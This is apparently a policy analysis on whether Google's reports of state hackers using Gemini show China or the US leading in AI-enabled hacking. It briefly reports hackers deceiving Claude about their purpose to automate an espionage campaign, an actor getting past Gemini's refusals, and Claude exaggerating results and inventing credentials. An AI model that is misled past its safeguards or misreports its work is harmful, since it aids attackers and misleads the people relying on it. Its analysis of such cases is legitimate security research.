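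A report by Anthropic seems to have influenced Congress more than any of Google's did. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the committee's leaders cited Anthropic's findings when they asked Google to testify in December 2025. At the hearing, recorded in the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles said that close ties among China's government, military, universities and businesses let the state adapt commercial technology quickly. Shri Thanedar, a senior Democrat, called China the most active and persistent cyber threat and criticized President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there. Neither mentioned Google's reports in his opening statement.

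In June 2026, Google's head of threat intelligence described a suspected Chinese actor's use of agentic tools in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), but she did not compare China with the United States. In the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Ogles said the United States led in the most advanced models, while Chinese companies were giving away cheaper ones that were good enough for most purposes. That comparison was about the AI industry and does not show which country is ahead in hacking.

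### Does Chinese use of Gemini show that American models are better?

If Chinese state hackers chose Gemini when they could have used a Chinese model, they may have thought Gemini was better. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Red Lines* (2026) that the best systems from China's seven leading developers were behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

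The gap between American and Chinese models was large on CyBench, a test of professional-level hacking challenges. According to *Red Lines*, which uses scores up to April 2026, Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could do common, straightforward security testing but needed human guidance for complex attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks alone that would otherwise take up a midlevel operator's time.

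However, most of the Chinese groups in Google's first report wanted scripts and explanations, and the gap between American and Chinese models was smaller for ordinary programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix complicated software problems, leading Chinese systems scored about 50%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 55%.

Hackers may also choose a model because it is convenient. CNAS thinks Chinese influence operators used American systems largely because those systems were free and easy to use, although the operators could have downloaded other models. Russia's APT28 built malware that queried Qwen, a Chinese model, but that is little evidence that Chinese models are better than American ones.

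Even if American models are better, Chinese hackers can benefit from them too. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, the leaders of the House committee warned of what Chinese state hackers could do "using commercially available U.S. AI systems". An American lead in models would give American hackers an advantage only where Chinese hackers could not get the same models. Ogles said that one developer had judged its most advanced model too dangerous to release and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so that they could fix their software. Restricted models like that could give the United States an advantage that Gemini's public chat page could not.

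### Copying American models

Chinese developers may also have copied some of American models' abilities through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a rival can also do it without permission. According to Lazzaro, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train R1. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked accounts they believed belonged to DeepSeek.

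In February 2026, Google reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini by "private sector entities all over the world", without singling out China (Google, 2026). It called these attempts a type of corporate espionage. Google also attributed some attempts to researchers, and said it had not seen advanced persistent threat (APT) groups attack leading AI models directly.

At the June hearing, by contrast, Ogles said that Chinese models had "capabilities distilled from our own laboratories" but lacked the safeguards. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, told the same hearing that foreign actors could use such capabilities against American infrastructure. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since some of the private firms Google meant may have been Chinese. Distillation suggests that American models were worth copying, but it also makes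 it harder for them to stay ahead.

### Are Chinese hackers adopting AI quickly?

Google found more than 20 Chinese groups using Gemini in 2024, and by 2026 some Chinese groups were working with agentic tools. This looks like quick adoption. Joyce told Congress that over the past year adversaries in general had gone beyond productivity gains and used AI to improve the "scale, speed, and sophistication" of their operations.

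The number of groups is weak evidence, though. Google's first report did not say how many Chinese groups it was tracking in total, so 20 could have been most of them or a small minority. And if every group now uses AI, as GTIG's John Hultquist thinks, a country with more hacking groups will have a higher count, regardless of how well those groups use it.

*Red Lines* cites separate evidence that the Chinese military is adopting AI, from a study of military purchasing records by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study found that the military was increasingly using advanced Chinese models, particularly Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, and that at least some units had begun to apply them to intelligence work. This use would not appear in Gemini's records. The study does not show that China is adopting AI faster than the United States, because that would require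 similar evidence about American forces.

### The missing American operations

CNAS cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude models to help with targeting in Iran in 2026, and that this enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the reports are right, American forces have also put AI to use quickly, though for choosing air strike targets rather than breaking into computers.

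Google is unlikely to fill this gap. GTIG's job is to protect Google and its customers, and governments keep their own hacking secret. Google also says in a policy paper that it works with defense organizations and supplies "democratic partners" with advanced tools, so it would have little reason to publish how those partners attack other countries.

Some analysts compare the two countries' hacking as a whole. In *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that China is now a peer and is ahead in some areas of offensive hacking. Shah notes that Dutch military intelligence recently put China "on an even footing" with the United States in this field. The commentary does not cite Google's reports.

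Shah's argument rests mostly on China's long access to American telecommunications and infrastructure networks, its supply of trained hackers, and its laws requiring companies to report newly found software flaws to the state. These are good reasons to take China seriously as a rival, but they do not depend on AI.

The parts about AI are much weaker. Shah takes Salt Typhoon's ability to find particular people in huge amounts of stolen data as a sign that it used language models, but ordinary database searches might have been enough. Shah also mentions suggestions that a few years ago China built its own version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. That would put China years ahead, which would be very surprising given how Chinese models score on public tests, so the claim needs stronger evidence.

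CNAS doubts that ranking the two countries is the right goal. It argues that a Chinese system able to run a hacking campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. This seems right for someone defending a power company. A ranking matters more to people deciding on export controls or research budgets, who would need evidence about both countries.

### What can't Google see?

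Even if Google published the same information about American hackers, its reports would cover only part of each country's AI use. Google raised this problem in January 2025, when it tried to explain why Russian groups hardly used Gemini. It suggested that they might have been avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian tools, running models on their own computers, or using other Western models.

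The same could be true of Chinese groups, which have many more domestic models to choose from. Leeron Walter of the data protection company Teramind similarly said in Fortune (2026) that hackers in Iran could download open-weight models such as Meta's Llama or China's DeepSeek. Hackers also have a practical reason to prefer DeepSeek-R1 because, according to CNAS, it refuses harmful hacking requests less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

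An invented example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose Google sees hackers from State A complete 100 tasks with Gemini, and hackers from State B also complete 100. The two states seem to be equally active. But suppose State A does only 10% of its AI work on Gemini, while State B does 60%. Dividing the tasks Google sees by Gemini's share of the work gives the true totals:

- State A: 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 tasks
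- State B: 100 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 167 tasks

State A is using AI six times as much. Google could not know this from its records, because they contain the 100 tasks but not the percentages.

Changes in Google's counts over time can mislead in the same way. If State B doubled its AI work the next year, to about 333 tasks, but moved most of it to its own computers and left only 15% on Gemini, Google would see 50 tasks. State B would appear to be losing interest in AI even though its use had doubled.

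The work Google doesn't see is probably also different from the work it sees. The most secretive groups have the most reason to avoid an American company's servers, so Google may see more of the routine work and the less careful hackers. That would make Chinese hackers look less advanced than they are, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

### What did Anthropic and OpenAI find?

In November 2025, the same month as Google's first follow-up report, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in an automated espionage campaign. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, the hackers targeted about 30 organizations around the world and got Claude to help by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude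 automated 80–90% of the campaign.

Read alone, Google's report that month suggested that Russia was doing the most advanced work with AI, because of APT28's malware, while Anthropic's suggested that China was. Three months later, Google wrote that it had no evidence of autonomous agents being used in real attacks. Google was presumably describing what it had seen itself, but the difference shows how much one company's view can leave out.

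The campaign was less successful than the 80–90% figure may suggest. Anthropic said the hackers got into only a small number of their targets, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented login details that did not work. The figure is also hard to interpret because people still made some of the decisions, and choosing a target or deciding what to steal could matter more than hundreds of automated steps. Outsiders cannot check the estimate against Anthropic's records, and Anthropic, like Google, sells AI models and has a commercial interest in how people see them.

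Just Security points out that Anthropic was able to find and stop the campaign because the hackers used a model it controlled. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to find, although the victims might still have noticed the break-ins.

Hackers may also divide their work between models. GigaLaw's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) describes an OpenAI report on users linked to China and Russia who combined ChatGPT with other models, such as DeepSeek, for phishing and covert influence campaigns. Each company might then see only part of an operation.

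A small amount of AI use can expose a much larger operation. *Red Lines* describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that OpenAI had banned by February 2026. Its user had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the records pointed to an ongoing program with thousands of coordinated accounts.

Even complete records of Gemini use could miss work done on Chinese models, so investigators need other sources to learn about it. CNAS cites leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that used a DeepSeek-based system to build psychological profiles and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents showed that the company worked with Chinese military and intelligence clients.

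### How much does Google's commercial interest matter?

Google has several interests in how people read its reports, and they favor different conclusions. It benefits if people believe that Gemini's safeguards work and that hackers gain little from the model, but it also sells security products, so it benefits if people worry about AI attacks. Joyce spent much of her written testimony on Google's defensive products, including CodeMender, an AI tool that finds and fixes software flaws. Google also promoted its security products alongside the November 2026 findings. Walker's request for helpful trade policy is most persuasive if America's lead is real but fragile, which is how Walker described it.

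These interests are a good reason to be skeptical of Google's broad claims, such as Walker's "narrow lead" or the announcement that an era of autonomous attacks had arrived, but a weaker reason to doubt the individual cases. Google is the only company with Gemini's records, and it has published some findings that reflect badly on it, including the case of the China-linked actor who got past Gemini's refusals in 2025.

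Joyce testified that GTIG had confirmed only one case of hackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, and that those hackers were criminals. She inferred that states, which she did not name, were doing significant research of the same kind, and she expected that other zero-days developed with AI were already in use.
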